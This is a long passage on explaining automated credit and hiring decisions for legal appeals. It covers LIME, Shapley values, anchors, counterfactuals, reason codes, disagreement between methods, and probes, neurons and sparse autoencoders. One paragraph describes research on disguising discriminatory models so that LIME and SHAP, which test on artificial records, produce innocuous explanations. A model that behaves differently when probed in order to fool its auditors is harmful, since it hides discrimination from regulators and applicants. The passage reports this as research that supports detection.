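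The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score of −0.60 might meet the first condition by knowing how often such scores are right. If the condition requires understanding why this candidate received that score, few people working with learned features could meet it, and more businesses would have to offer the opt-out or the appeal.

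Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on the same day. Draft rules under it address both the reasons people should receive and what makes a human review meaningful. If a model learns its own features, the lender may be unable to improve the reasons it gives by much, however strict the requirement, but it can always give the reviewer more time, access to the applicant's records and the power to rerun the model without the disputed payment.

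## Explanations computed from a model's inputs and outputs

Some explanation methods only require running the model, so a lender can use them even if it cannot say what coordinate 2 measures. A program changes entries in the applicant's file, records how the score changes, and uses the results to explain the decision. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation because a separate method computes it after the model has produced the score. The best-known kinds are LIME, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactual explanations.

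### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values are both feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the responsibility for one output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this by fitting a simple model to the complex one around a single applicant. A program makes many copies of her file with small random changes, runs the model $f$ on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the linear function $g$ that best matches the model on those copies. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) write the quantity to minimise as

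$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $x'$ runs over the copies, $\pi_x(x')$ is the weight of each copy, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many inputs. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. A negative coefficient on card use means that, for files much like hers, more card use lowers the score.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the gains of a joint project among its members. In a credit decision, the members are the entries in the applicant's file, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's. Suppose a model estimates the probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone above 0.42. The reference applicant has no missed payments and low card use. The applicant's file differs in two entries, a missed payment (A) and high card use (B).

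| Entries taken from our applicant's file | Estimated probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | Approved |
| A only | 0.40 | Refused |
| B only | 0.45 | Approved |
| Both | 0.25 | Refused |

Together the two entries lower the estimate by 0.25. How much each one contributes depends on which the program changes first. If A goes first, it accounts for 0.10 and B for the remaining 0.15. If B goes first, it accounts for 0.05 and A for 0.20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so A gets −0.15 and B gets −0.10. For $n$ inputs, the share of input $k$ is

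$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ come from the applicant and the rest from the reference. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $k$. Two inputs require four runs of the model and three require eight. Each further input doubles the number, so software for large models has to approximate.

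The applicant can't tell from the shares what a correction would achieve. Removing the missed payment would raise her estimate by 0.20, to 0.45, and get her the loan. Lowering her card use would raise it by 0.15, to 0.40, and the lender would still refuse her.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor is a rule that almost always settles the decision for files near the applicant's. Let $z$ be a random file from that neighbourhood and $\hat{d}(z)$ the model's decision on it. The precision of a rule $B$ is

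$$\mathrm{prec}(B) = P\big(\hat{d}(z) = \hat{d}(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } B\big) = 1 - \delta,$$

so a rule with a precision of 0.98 has exceptions in 2% of cases. Freiesleben and colleagues extracted an anchor from a small decision tree that they had trained on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan cases. The tree refused everyone who had a low code for checking account status and wanted to borrow for more than 31.5 months. The rule covered 83 people in the training data, with no exceptions.

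A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. Usually a program searches for the smallest one,

$$x_c = \arg\min_{z:\ \hat{d}(z) \neq \hat{d}(x)} \lVert z - x \rVert.$$

Someone has to define the distance, for example by deciding how many months of employment count as much as €1,000 of income.

Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a much larger tree on the same data and looked for the refused applicant who was closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. LIME gave the amount a positive coefficient of 0.0614, which also implies that asking for more would help. The advice is absurd, but the model was also poor, with only 68% of test cases right. Since 70% of the applicants were good risks, a lender that approved everyone would have been right more often.

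### From shares to reason codes

Lenders give their reasons for a refusal in short standard phrases, often called reason codes. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022) propose a way to choose them. The lender picks an approved applicant as a reference and compares that person's log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a default probability $p$, with the refused applicant's. It then divides the difference into Shapley shares and reports the inputs with the largest shares. For our applicant, the notice would probably list the missed payment first and high card use second.

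Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, who examine the procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, report that the bank later applied for a patent on it. They point out that the procedure can omit the most useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and high card use raise someone's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

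| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if she corrects this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the lender had recorded her card balance wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. Regulation B's commentary forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, but it has no rule for dividing joint effects.

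Ranking factors by the last column can also fail. Some models apply a penalty if either of two entries is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would rank at the bottom even though together they caused the penalty.

### What a clash with intuition proves

An explanation may conflict with an applicant's common sense, for example by showing that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that she can conclude very little from this conflict, even if her intuition is correct. Let $d(x)$ be the correct decision for a file $x$ given the true probabilities, and let "nearby" mean within a distance $\varepsilon$ of her own file.

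Their Theorem 1 concerns counterfactuals and the intuition that similar people deserve the same decision. If $d(x) = d(x_c)$ and $\lVert x - x_c \rVert < \varepsilon$, but the model decides the two cases differently, then

$$\hat{d}(z) \neq d(z) \quad \text{for some nearby } z.$$

The two people received different decisions when the correct decision was the same for both, so at least one of the decisions they received is wrong, though it may be the other person's.

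They give a counterexample, adapted slightly here, in which it is. Each applicant has one feature $x$ between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment is $p(x) = x$, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The lender's model estimates $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ otherwise, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The applicant can rightly say that two such similar people should get the same answer. She has found a real mistake, but it is the other person's loan. Both should have been refused, because their chances of repaying are only 20% and 26%.

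Theorem 2 concerns LIME and the intuition that more of a good thing should not hurt. Suppose the true probability of repayment never falls as feature $k$ rises, but LIME gives $k$ a negative coefficient $w_k$. Suppose also that LIME samples only nearby files and varies their features independently. If

$$E\big[(g(z) - \hat{p}(z))^2\big] < \mathrm{Var}(w_k z_k),$$

then $\hat{p}(z) \neq p(z)$ for some nearby $z$. The left side measures how badly LIME's line fits the model. A function that never falls cannot follow a falling line any better than a constant can, and a constant misses it by at least the variance on the right. If LIME's line fits more closely than that, the model cannot match the truth everywhere nearby. This conclusion is weaker than that of Theorem 1, because a wrong probability can still be on the correct side of the threshold.

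Theorem 3 concerns anchors and the intuition that some facts are reason enough for a decision. Suppose condition $A$ is sufficient for approval, but an anchor $B$ leads to refusal with precision $1 - \delta$. If all the sampled files are nearby and $P(A \cap B) > \delta$, then again $\hat{d}(z) \neq d(z)$ for some nearby $z$. This is because the anchor has exceptions in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the sample, so if more files than that satisfy both conditions, the model refuses at least one person it should approve.

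Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so a lender could accept all three results and still stand by its refusal. In Huang and Grote's terms, such a clash might justify a review but cannot overturn the decision. The intuition may also be wrong, since Freiesleben and colleagues note that very high incomes can go with irregular cash flow, which may make repayment less likely.

The theorems do not cover every use of an explanation, because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the lender's criteria. If a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan had she been married, she does not need to prove that the model is inaccurate, because Regulation B forbids denying credit on the basis of marital status.

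### Which faults a counterfactual exposes

Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination, one of the three types of faulty decision that Huang and Grote examine. A rejected candidate who learns that he would have got an interview if he were white may need nothing more to contest the decision. A counterfactual about Kyle Behm's personality test would not have been enough, because it could not show that his disorder was irrelevant to the job.

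Changing one protected characteristic at a time can miss even direct discrimination. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have rejected a candidate if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have accepted her if she had been a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination of protected characteristics. With eight characteristics and only one alternative for each, there are 255 combinations to test.

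The next type is a failure to generalize, where a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for this person. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, might learn from a counterfactual that the model would not have predicted chronic fatigue if he ate meat. He would then know which pattern to dispute, but the counterfactual would not give him the medical knowledge he needs to explain why the pattern does not apply to him.

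Counterfactuals are least reliable at revealing errors in data or computation. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a clerical error, an outdated figure or a wrong formula has made her ratio of debt to income look too high. If her real ratio is 35% and the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below 40%, she can see that something is wrong. But the bank might tell her only that a larger deposit would have been enough, which reveals nothing about the error. Such mistakes are more or less random, so no rule for selecting counterfactuals will reliably expose them. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

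### Choosing among true explanations

Aisha's bank could truthfully have given her either explanation. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, and it is worse when the decision maker has something to hide. In one of their examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, the smallest change by the employer's measure. He would also have got it if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change tells the truth but conceals the discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an inadmissible feature and is robust enough to justify a review. Requiring the employer to state its main reason would not protect him, because race can change the outcome without being the main reason.

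Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) take this argument further in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects a complaint does not, and the bank usually chooses the explanation method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the aims of transparency law when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. They also doubt that outside checks would help much. An examiner can test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, but an examiner with enough access to test more than that could test the decisions directly and would hardly need the explanation.

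This is convincing for explanations that the lender selects. It matters less when the applicant uses a what-if query to choose the change herself, because the lender then cannot pick a harmless one.

### Raw tokens instead of patterns

All these methods explain a decision in terms of the model's inputs. On a points card, the inputs are features that people defined, so a share for "missed payments" refers to something the applicant can check. In a model like nuFormer, most inputs are tokens, such as a weekday or a fragment of a shop's name, and a Shapley calculation could divide the refusal among as many as 2,048 of them. But the refusal may depend on a relationship between many tokens, such as deposits that arrive less and less regularly, which no single input represents.

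Dividing the effect can hide such a pattern. Suppose 40 transactions together lower the applicant's score by 0.80, and none of them has any effect without the others. Each gets a share of −0.02. A single payment to a bar that lowers the score by 0.05 on its own then ranks first, and the notice gives it as the main reason. A counterfactual search could also miss the pattern, because no single change will reveal it if it is still recognisable after any one transaction is removed.

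The lender could combine tokens into groups and calculate a share for each group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) do this for ordinary credit data in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They replace a card's balance, limit and utilization together, since changing only one would produce a record that no applicant could have. With transactions, it is much less obvious which groups to use. The main reason might be restaurants if the lender groups by type of shop, or March if it groups by date, and neither has to correspond to anything the model learned. Sudjianto and Burakov add that a group's share does not generally equal the sum of its members' shares, so the lender cannot avoid choosing groups beforehand by adding up the tokens' shares afterwards.

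The same difficulty arises with images. If an employer uses a model to score video interviews, the explanation divides the score among pixels. A heat map may show that the area around a candidate's eyes mattered, but not whether the model responded to her age, her glasses or the lighting.

Learned features also make explanations much less useful for an appeal. Most people have a view on whether a higher income should help an applicant, so they can notice when a LIME explanation contradicts it, but few have any view on whether another grocery payment on the 28th should help. The counterfactual about marriage also becomes hard to test. The file doesn't record marital status, so the lender would have to invent the transactions the applicant would have made if she were married.

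Counterfactuals about particular records, such as the missed payment, are much more reliable, because the lender can still remove the record and run the model again.

### When methods disagree

A lender can choose among explanation methods as well as among counterfactuals. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing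 a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

More recent work suggests that the word "disagreement" is often misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of the methods compute different quantities, so we should not expect them to give the same answer. A fair comparison must at least use the same model output and the same baseline, the reference point that stands for an absent input. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a feature that matters under one baseline can become irrelevant under another. In the two-input example above, if the reference applicant also has high card use, her estimate is 0.45 and she still gets the loan. The missed payment then receives the entire difference of −0.20, and card use receives nothing.

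Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov measured how much this choice matters. They trained a model on simulated credit records, then explained 400 refusals in each of five runs by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random from everyone who had only just passed, and in the other they picked those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32% of the refused applicants, even though the model and the records were the same. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

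The table shows the case they chose to illustrate a large change. The applicant has one seriously overdue account and uses 53% of her card limit. Positive numbers count against her, and minor factors make up the rest of each total.

| | Compared with random applicants who just passed | Compared with similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use in the comparison group | 53% | 27% |
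| People in the group with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Share for overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share for card borrowing | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share for length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

A notice based on the first comparison would not mention card borrowing, so she would have no reason to check whether the lender had recorded her balance correctly. Her second reason would be the length of her credit history, more than 24 years. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that a long history raises the risk of people who use their cards heavily, so this reason is not the obvious mistake it appears to be. Regulation B's commentary mentions comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and both comparison groups could fit that description.

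The reasons can also change with the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models of credit card default in Taiwan using SHAP, a common way of calculating Shapley shares. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks across models, but the ranks of those in the middle often changed a great deal. A notice that lists several reasons may well include some from the middle, so a lender that retrains its model could give the same person different secondary reasons.

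### Explanations that hide discrimination

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could hide discrimination. They built models that decided purely by race, or by sex for the German Credit dataset, and disguised them so that LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations. Both methods test a model on artificial records, and a model can be built to behave differently on those than on real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to counter such attacks.

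The disguised models still discriminated when they assessed real applicants, so anyone who could compare decisions across many real files would have noticed the discrimination. This supports Bordt and colleagues' view that examiners should test decisions directly. A lender whose model has learned to recognise marital status from joint bills may not need a disguise, because marital status is not a named input and so cannot appear in the explanation.

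### Is a post hoc explanation an after-the-fact justification?

The *Chenery* rule limits an agency to the grounds it gave when it made its decision. A critic could argue that the rule should also exclude post hoc explanations. No official at the rent agency considered the recipient's deposits when the model stopped her benefit. If a chart later shows the deposits as the reason, a separate program picked them out, and the agency may have chosen that program's settings after it knew which decision it had to defend. The rule doesn't bind private lenders, but their post hoc explanations are open to the same suspicion.

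Defenders can reply that a faithful explanation reports the original ground for a decision rather than adding a new one. An expert who runs the stored model on the stored file measures what produced the score at the time, unlike a lawyer who changes the basis of the decision by thinking of a better argument a year later. Regulation B is compatible with this view because it requires reasons to describe the factors actually scored but lets lenders choose how to select those reasons.

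The reply is right about some explanations. "Without the missed payment, the score would have been 0.32" was already true when the lender refused the applicant, and anyone with the stored model and file can confirm it. The reply is less convincing for Shapley shares, because they depend on a reference applicant and a grouping of inputs that the original decision did not determine. Sudjianto and Burakov's two comparisons both describe the model accurately but give different leading reasons, so an agency that picks one of them after someone sues is choosing the ground for its decision after making it.

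Requiring explanations to be faithful does not settle which explanation to give, because tests of faithfulness can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the result stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the result changes. Suppose an application contains two bad entries, either of which is enough for a refusal, and the explanation names only one. The explanation passes the first test because the named entry alone leads to a refusal, but it fails the second because the other entry still does. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people must decide what an explanation is supposed to claim before they can judge whether it is faithful.

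An agency could therefore answer much of the objection by fixing its method, reference and number of reasons in advance, and storing the resulting explanation with each decision. It could not then choose a more convenient explanation later.

However, a Shapley share shows only that overdue accounts moved the score. It does not commit the agency to the view that they should affect it, as an official's stated reason would. With a points card, someone at least chose overdue accounts as a factor. When a model has learned the pattern itself, even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe a cause that nobody adopted as a reason.

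## Finding and testing the features inside a model

An attribution method can show that a grocery payment lowered an applicant's score, but it cannot identify the pattern that the network found in her spending. Interpretability researchers look for such patterns in the numbers inside the network. If they could show that a pattern meaning "repays payday loans" had led to her rejection, she could dispute it much as she would dispute an entry on a points card. Most of this research concerns language models, which are transformers like nuFormer, so the methods should also work on credit models, although findings about language models may not apply to them.

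### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a known fact about customers from their embeddings. Suppose our applicant suspects that the lender's model penalises her for being unmarried. An expert can collect the embeddings of customers who have stated their marital status, and fit a direction $v$ and a constant $c$ so that $v \cdot h + c$ is high when the embedding $h$ belongs to an unmarried customer and low when it belongs to a married one. If the probe also predicts marital status for customers the expert did not use to fit it, the embeddings contain information about marital status.

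That information may have no effect on the score. To find out, the expert can remove the direction from the applicant's embedding. If $v$ has length 1, the edited embedding is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v,$$

and the score changes by $-(v \cdot h)(w \cdot v)$. Take her four-number embedding from before, with its score of −0.60, and suppose the probe's direction is $(0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0)$. Then $v \cdot h = 1.16$ and $w \cdot v = -0.94$, so this direction contributes −1.09. Without it she would score 0.49 and get the loan. If $w \cdot v$ were zero, removing the direction would not change anyone's score, however well the probe predicted marital status.

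This would be good evidence for starting a review, but the lender could reply that unmarried customers differ from married ones in other ways, such as paying the whole rent themselves, and that the same direction may also carry that information. The expert would have to compare married and unmarried customers with similar rents to separate marital status from rent.

A probe also requires someone to suspect the right feature and have labeled examples of it. An applicant who doesn't know why the model rejected her needs a method that identifies candidate features.

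### Single neurons

One place to look for features is in the network's neurons. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation $a$, and adds $a$ times a fixed vector $u$ to the token's vector. If nothing rescales the final vector, the neuron's direct contribution to a linear score with weight vector $w$ is $a(w \cdot u)$. The neuron may also affect the score indirectly, through later layers.

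There is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful than individual coordinates of an embedding. The lender could replace coordinate 2 with a mixture of coordinates without changing anyone's score, but it generally cannot do this with neurons, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

For years most researchers thought that single neurons were hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

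In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on how an auditor treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

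Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron responds to only one thing. A neuron in a credit model might respond to payday lenders in one applicant's history and casinos in another's, and add the same signal of risk each time. If that neuron were labeled "payday lenders", it could lower the score of someone who had never borrowed from one.

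### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are spread across many neurons, researchers have to separate them first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For an embedding $h$, they compute

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

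The encoder turns $h$ into a list of features $f$, which is usually longer than $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either inactive or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding as $\hat{h}$. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the decoder adds in proportion to the activation $f_i$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss such as

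$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises large activations, so the network learns to reconstruct each embedding from few features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and worse reconstructions. Engineers usually fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

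Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, on the small language model GPT-2. On average, only 35 to 44 features were active at a time, so a person could read through the active ones for one input.

An analyst names each feature the autoencoder finds, usually with a language model's help, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. If nearly all the customers with the highest values of feature 212 had repaid payday lenders, the analyst would call it "payday-loan repayments". *Position* (2025) argues that autoencoders are best used to discover concepts nobody knew to look for. This would suit an applicant with no particular suspicion, but a probe is more direct if she already suspects something.

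### Splitting a refusal into features

With a linear score, an autoencoder's features can be put into a form much like a points card. Let $e = h - \hat{h}$ be the reconstruction error, the part of the embedding that the decoder fails to rebuild. Substituting $h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + e$ into the score gives

$$s = w \cdot h + b = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \big(w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b\big) + w \cdot e.$$

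Each feature contributes its activation times a fixed number of points, $w \cdot d_i$. The next term is the same for everyone, and the last is whatever the features don't capture. The equation is exact, and it would apply to the linear models that Revolut fitted to PRAGMA's embeddings.

Suppose the lender refuses a second applicant, who scores −0.30 where 0 is needed, and an analyst breaks down her score.

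| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Regular salary" | +0.45 |
| "Rent paid on time" | +0.25 |
| "Payday-loan repayments" | −0.50 |
| "Frequent cash withdrawals" | −0.20 |
| Constants | +0.10 |
| Named features and constants | +0.10 |
| Unexplained remainder | −0.40 |
| Score | −0.30 |

She may have grounds for appeal. If she never took out a payday loan, and the payments went to a landlord whose company has a similar name, she can produce the lease. Without that feature she would score 0.20 and the lender would approve her.

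But suppose she did take out payday loans and accepts that they should count. The named features and constants, including the deduction for the loans, add up to 0.10, which is enough for approval. The remainder lowers the score enough for a refusal, and nobody can tell her what it represents. If the lender sent her only the named features, they would imply that she should have got the loan.

The remainder can be large even when the reconstruction is accurate. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 numbers, as in nuFormer, and customers vary equally in every direction. The score depends on only one direction, $w$, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. An autoencoder could lose that direction and still reproduce 99.9% of the variation between customers. A lender could add the squared error in the score, $(w \cdot e)^2$, to the training loss, but the autoencoder might then learn a feature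 for the score itself. The analyst would probably label it "likely to default", and the applicant would learn nothing new from that.

### Five tests for a ground of appeal

For a feature to do the work of a line on a points card, it should pass five tests:

- Its label predicts which new cases will activate it.
- Removing it changes the decision about this person.
- The named features cover most of the score.
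- A second analyst or training run finds it again.
- The person appealing, or an expert acting for her, can get enough access to check.

The evidence needed for a feature should depend partly on who relies on it. An applicant who shows that a feature for marital status led to her refusal does not have to explain the rest of the score, and a plausible label for the feature may be enough to start a review. A lender that uses named features to show that a refusal was proper should have to pass every test, because any unnamed part of the score could be improper.

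### Whether the label predicts new cases

Researchers test a feature's label by giving it to a language model, which guesses which new inputs activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct guesses on inputs that were not used to write the label.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested feature labels for autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the language model Pythia 160M. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the typical label was informative but too unreliable to settle a disputed refusal.

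More recent work has produced better labels for neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A lender could run a similar check by creating artificial bank histories that include payday loans and seeing whether the feature responds.

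Random text is an easy comparison, however. Most random bank histories contain no borrowing at all, so a test against them would not show whether a feature for payday loans also responds to credit card repayments. Even a high score can mislead when few people fit the label. Suppose 200 of a lender's 10,000 customers have payday loans, and the feature is active for 95% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would be active for 190 customers with payday loans and 490 without. The label would score 95% in a test with equal numbers from each group, yet 72% of the people losing points would never have had such a loan. Such a result would make the second applicant's claim that the feature is wrong about her quite plausible, but she would need the lender's figures for its real customers to argue this.

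A label can also describe what activates a neuron but miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates the neuron omits the name.

The harder problem is that features can get good labels even when training did little to shape them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had part of the network fixed at random values or the feature directions kept close to random starting points.

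| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely features can edit the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good label is weak evidence that the analyst has found a pattern the model uses, although these versions of the autoencoder may still have learned a good deal. In one of them, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of freedom in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. The breakdown of the second applicant's score doesn't show this either, because the remainder absorbs any difference and the breakdown would add up even with random directions.

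### Whether removing the feature changes the decision

An intervention is a more direct test. The analyst sets a feature's activation to zero, or to its average value across customers, and calculates the score again. The choice between zero and the average hardly matters for a rare feature, because its average is close to zero, but for a common one, such as regular salary, it could determine whether the new score still leads to a refusal.

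Removing a feature at the last step of a linear model requires only subtraction. Removing "payday-loan repayments" raises the second applicant's score by 0.50, more than the 0.30 she needed. An analyst who removes a feature earlier in the network has to rerun the later layers, which may respond to the change in unexpected ways. If the lender instead corrected the bank records by deleting the disputed payments and reran the whole model, other features and the remainder could also change, so the new score might not be 0.20.

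Experiments on language models suggest that removing a single unit will often have too little effect. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the neurons that cause particular behaviour and found that about 100 could control it on one benchmark. An expert who switched off only the neuron with the clearest label might therefore wrongly conclude that the pattern made no difference.

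The result can also depend on how finely the autoencoder divides its features. Leask and colleagues show that a broad feature in a small autoencoder may become several narrower features in a larger one. Suppose a larger autoencoder split the second applicant's feature into "payday loans under €200" and "payday loans over €200", each contributing −0.25. Removing either feature would leave her score at −0.05, so she would still be refused, but removing both would get her the loan. A lender that tested one feature at a time could truthfully report that neither had changed the decision, so an expert should also remove related features together.

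### How much of the score the names cover

Covering most of the score is a loose standard, and the distance to the threshold gives a stricter one. Let $r$ be the total contribution of everything without a reliable name, including active features that nobody has labeled. If

$$|r| < |s - \tau|,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, then removing the unnamed part could not reverse the decision. The second applicant missed the threshold by 0.30 and her remainder is 0.40, so the explanation fails. The same remainder would be harmless for someone who scored −2.

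A larger autoencoder leaves less unexplained, but with diminishing returns. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 autoencoder had 128 times as many features as their smallest, and its average reconstruction error was 58% lower. When they inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller autoencoder had been missing information altogether. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no counterpart in the smallest autoencoder.

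Korznikov and colleagues tested what autoencoders miss by creating artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. If the same is true of credit models, the named features would describe ordinary customers best. They would explain less of the score of someone with an unusual financial life, who may have the most reason to appeal.

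Using neurons as the features leaves no reconstruction error, since they are part of the model, but there are a great many of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. EU law requires a concise and intelligible explanation, and a list of 14,000 neurons would not be one. An average rise of 2.9% also does not show how much the discarded neurons mattered to the decision about one person.

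A full account of how a network works may not arrive soon. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking whole models into understandable components, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Part of that work is finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, which is much closer to what an appeal needs.

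### Whether a second analyst finds the same feature

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order. Only the random numbers at the start differed. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d \rVert\,\lVert d' \rVert},$$

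which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner by both its encoder and decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

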